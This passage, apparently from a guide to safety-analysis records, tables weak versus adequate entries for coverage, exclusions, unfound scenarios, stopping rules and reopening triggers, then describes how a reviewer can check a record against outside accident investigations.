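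| Entry lag | "We used the latest version" | "July 2026 file; papers and supplier notices searched to 1 September; two attacks added that have no entry" |
| Incident records | "No similar incidents" | The databases and search terms, five reversing accidents read in full, and one new cause |
| Exclusions | "Poisoned add-ons: not applicable" | "Poisoned add-ons: the assistant has no third-party tools. Reopen if the operator installs one" |
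| Unfound scenarios | "The list is complete" | "46 known. Estimated total 60, or 71 by group. Search next among scenarios without the detector" |
| Stopping rule | "The project reached its deadline" | "A third analyst, working alone, found 12 known scenarios and no new ones" |
| Reopening | "Annual review" | Six named events, each with a person who watches for it |

A reviewer can test even an adequate record by choosing three accident investigations the team did not use and checking whether the analysis covers the causes they identified. If, for instance, the record has no scenario in which a vehicle moves off with someone underneath, the reviewer should ask which controller or question the team left out and have the team recheck that part of the system.
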